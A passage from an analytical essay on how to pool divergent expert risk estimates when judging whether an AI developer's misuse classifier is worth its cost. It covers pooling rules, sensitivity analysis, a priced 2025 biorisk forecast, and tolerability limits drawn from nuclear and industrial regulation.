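in millions of dollars, which is true when w is above 26 per cent. In the earlier illustration of how seed questions work, one more wrong answer cut an expert's weight from 44 to 20 per cent. A single question about something else entirely could therefore decide whether the developer buys the classifier.

Applying a disproportion factor sharply reduces the weight C's estimate needs, to 8 per cent at a factor of 2 and 1.4 per cent at a factor of 3. At a factor of 10, B's estimate alone is enough. A regulator who has settled on a factor of 3 therefore doesn't need to decide whether C deserves a tenth of the weight or half of it, only whether C's view can be dismissed almost completely.

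If A keeps some weight, C needs slightly more. When A and B share the rest equally, the verdict changes at a weight of 30 per cent for C. Equal weights give C 33 per cent, so the linear pool approves the safeguard only narrowly. A reader who saw only "986 million dollars" would probably not guess that.

### Leaving the experts unpooled

The decision rules that EPA's twelve experts introduced can be applied without pooling the estimates. The classifier loses $873 million a year by A's estimate and $634 million by B's, but gains $1.76 billion by C's. The third row of the table covers the case where the classifier would remove all the risk in question.

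| Rule | Buy the classifier | Do without it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of experts in favour | 1 | 2 | Do without it |
| Worst result, compared with doing nothing | Loss of $873 million (A) | 0 | Do without it |
| Worst total of cost and remaining harm | $900 million (any expert) | $2.66 billion (C) | Buy it |
| Largest regret | $873 million (A) | $1.76 billion (C) | Buy it |

So keeping the experts' estimates separate does not avoid the problem here. It did for EPA because all twelve of its experts put the benefit above the cost. Here the rules split evenly on whether the safeguard is worth its cost, and the two versions of the worst-case rule give opposite answers.

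With a factor of 10, B would favour the classifier too, which would change the count of experts but not the second row, because A would still reject the classifier. Someone who wants the classifier refused can always choose the second row's rule as long as A stays on the panel, and someone who wants it approved can point to the regret C would feel.

### Why expected loss points to the mean

Suppose one safeguard is certain to remove a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. Another has a 10 per cent chance of removing a risk of 1 in 100 a year and a 90 per cent chance of doing nothing. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe next year, because 10 per cent of 1 in 100 is 1 in 1,000. A buyer who cares about expected loss should pay the same for either, even though the two distributions differ.

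This remains true for a buyer who dreads catastrophe. Such a buyer has reason to put a higher price on the damage, say 3 trillion dollars instead of 1 trillion, which triples every benefit in the first table. Their dread doesn't justify replacing the mean probability with a median or a 95th percentile. Someone might still prefer the first safeguard because they dislike relying on a number nobody knows, but they should state that preference separately.

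The argument for the mean supports the linear pool if the weights are the experts' chances of being right. The linear pool fits A, B and C better than the logarithmic pool because they have different theories about attackers. The logarithmic pool would suit experts who make different errors in reading the same evidence.

American nuclear policy has used both summaries, with means in the dispute over earthquakes at eastern plants and a median in the NRC's old benchmark for new plants. A median may be fine for comparing a new plant with old ones assessed the same way, but it is a poor guide for a purchase. In the first table, a buyer who used the linear pool's median would undervalue the classifier almost tenfold.

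### When one careless expert sets the policy

The obvious objection is that C's estimate accounts for 90 per cent of the linear pool's mean. If C misread the question and gave an estimate ten times too high, the same method with the corrected estimate gives a benefit of 186 million dollars, and the developer will spend 900 million a year because of C's mistake.

Even if C kept the median at 1 in 1,000, widening the range from a factor of ten each way to a factor of a hundred would raise C's expected benefit from 2.66 billion dollars to about 25 billion, even when the analyst counts every impossible probability above 1 as exactly 1. The pooled benefit would rise almost ninefold because C had become less sure. The arithmetic is correct, but this way of pooling gives a great deal of influence to whichever expert is vaguest about a high estimate.

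The simplest defence is trimming, in which the analyst drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. With three experts that leaves only B's estimate, so the benefit falls to 266 million dollars, the same as under the logarithmic pool. Trimming both ends pulls the result down because a high estimate adds far more to a mean than an equally extreme low one takes away. Trimming works better on larger panels. With eleven experts whose medians run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 in equal steps on a logarithmic scale, each as sure as A, B and C, trimming one from each end lowers the benefit only from 652 million to 498 million dollars. In the three-expert case, trimming also discards C's view whether or not C had a good reason for it.

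Capping keeps every expert but limits the size of the effects that count. If the analyst treats any effect above 1 per cent a year as exactly 1 per cent, C's benefit falls to 2.09 billion dollars and the pool's to 793 million. The cost is then 1.13 times the pooled benefit, so the classifier fails. It would pass if the cap were above about 2.2 per cent a year.

C's 95th percentile is 1 per cent a year, so on a plain comparison the classifier passes under the linear pool only because of a tail that came from the analyst's choice of curve. The remedy is to ask C for the 99th percentile, not to choose a cap that feels reasonable. A cap is easier to defend when it follows from something the experts accept, for example that a safeguard cannot remove more risk than there was to begin with.

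Sensitivity analysis varies the assumptions to see which ones matter. HSE expects employers to do it, particularly when they use cost-benefit analysis to argue against further precautions. Here, a 10 per cent cost overrun would reverse the result under the linear pool, and so would lowering C's median by a tenth. Using HSE's discount rates, 3.5 per cent for costs and in effect 1.5 per cent for health benefits, would lower every ratio in the first table by about a tenth over ten years. Switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool has a much larger effect, raising the ratio 3.7-fold, so an analysis that varies the discount rate but not the pool would miss the more important assumption.

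At equal weights, buying the classifier now has an expected net benefit of 86 million dollars a year. If the developer could first learn which expert's distribution was correct, it would buy the classifier only if C's was, and the expected net benefit would rise to 588 million a year. The difference, about 500 million a year, is the most that learning who is right could be worth. Even a study that only partly settled whether C's few capable attackers exist could easily repay its cost. Waiting a year for the study without the classifier would sacrifice 86 million in expected net benefit, which the developer could avoid by running the classifier in the meantime.

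Sensitivity analysis is the only one of the three compromises that doesn't implicitly settle the question, but it doesn't produce a verdict either. DOE's treatment of its fifth ground-motion expert is a reasonable model for the next step, which is to keep the outlier in the ordinary estimate but check the result without that person before spending heavily. For this classifier, the check would show that the whole case depends on C.

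### Pricing the 2025 biorisk forecast

The same method can be applied to a real forecast. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the specialists' median estimates of the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median fell from 1.25 per cent to 0.4 per cent with a package of safeguards. If an epidemic costs 1 trillion dollars, the difference of 0.85 percentage points is worth 8.5 billion dollars a year.

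That would justify a good deal of spending, but the figure leaves out several things.

| What the figure leaves out | What it could do to the $8.5 billion |
|---|---|
| The chance that AI reaches that level of ability | A 10 per cent chance would reduce it to $850 million |
| How much of the effect comes from the safeguards on models | If model safeguards and DNA screening each cut the risk by 43 per cent, whichever came second would be worth $3.1 billion |
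| The specialists' mean reduction | Two invented panels with these same medians had mean reductions worth $4.2 billion and $17.5 billion |
| The size of the epidemic | The study counts anything above 100,000 deaths, and the worst cases could cost far more than $1 trillion |
| Other harms, such as smaller outbreaks and cyberattacks | Would raise it, if the same safeguards also prevent them |
| What the package costs | Not in the figure, and would include the lost benefits of models that anyone can download |

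The first two adjustments together matter most for a developer. An expert who gives the scenario a 10 per cent chance, and who expects screening to be in place already, would value the model safeguards at about 310 million dollars a year. That figure covers every developer's safeguards, so one company's classifier would account for only part of it. The 310 million is somewhat too low, because it counts no benefit if AI helps fewer people than the scenario assumes. The study also asked about a scenario in which AI enables 10 per cent of non-experts to make the virus, and the package brought the risk close to its baseline there too.

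As an estimate of what a classifier is worth today, the 8.5 billion dollars could easily be more than ten times too high.

### Limits and rankings

Some decisions do not compare cost and benefit. Before releasing a model, a developer or regulator may need to know whether the risk that remains after the safeguards is tolerable, which requires an upper bound on that risk. ONR treats tolerability as separate from the duty to reduce risk, and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a justification for an intolerable risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards, holds that an operator with an intolerable risk cannot show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. ONR thinks a risk could meet that test and still be unacceptable, but under either view the operator has to act.

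Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of intolerable AI risks to arms control and the bans on chemical and biological weapons, rather than to cost-benefit analysis. That tradition prohibits some risks outright instead of managing them. They also find that most analyses of catastrophic AI risk are still too qualitative to help much in setting such limits or choosing between safeguards.

The choice of pool affects an upper bound differently from a mean. Suppose A, B and C each think the classifier removes half the risk, so that their distributions for the remaining risk are the same as for the risk removed. A regulator sets a limit of 1 in 500 a year. If the mean has to be below the limit, the model passes under both pools, with a mean of about 1 in 1,000 under the linear pool and 1 in 3,750 under the logarithmic. But if the regulator wants to be 95 per cent sure that the risk is below the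 limit, the model fails under the linear pool, where the chance of exceeding the limit is 11 per cent, and passes under the logarithmic, where it is 1.6 per cent.

For this purpose, the width of the pool matters more than its centre, and a pool that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide. That favours the linear pool, with the experts' upper percentiles printed beside it. C alone gives a 31 per cent chance that the limit is breached, which a regulator ought to know before giving approval.

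Ranking safeguards is often much easier than pricing them. A company with a fixed budget may only need to know which of two safeguards removes more risk per dollar. If A, B and C all think that access controls would remove twice as much risk per dollar as the classifier, with the same relative uncertainty, then access controls rank first under either pool and under quantile averaging, because the hundredfold disagreement about the overall risk affects both safeguards equally.

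When the experts disagree about the safeguards' relative merits, the choice of pool can change which safeguard ranks first. Suppose all three experts put the median effect of access controls at 1 in 5,000 a year and are as sure of it as they are about the classifier. Access controls are then worth 533 million dollars a year under either pool. The classifier is worth 986 million under the linear pool, which ranks it first, and 266 million under the logarithmic pool, which ranks it second. An analyst can easily check for this disagreement by having each expert rank the safeguards before pooling their estimates.

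A ranking cannot show whether even the best safeguard is worth buying, and British law would not let an operator consider only the top-ranked one. HSE requires every measure, or combination of measures, that is reasonably practicable, and does not let operators choose a less protective option because it is much cheaper. It also wants them to assess each option against the same starting point. If AI safeguards overlap, the analyst would also have to assess them in combination.
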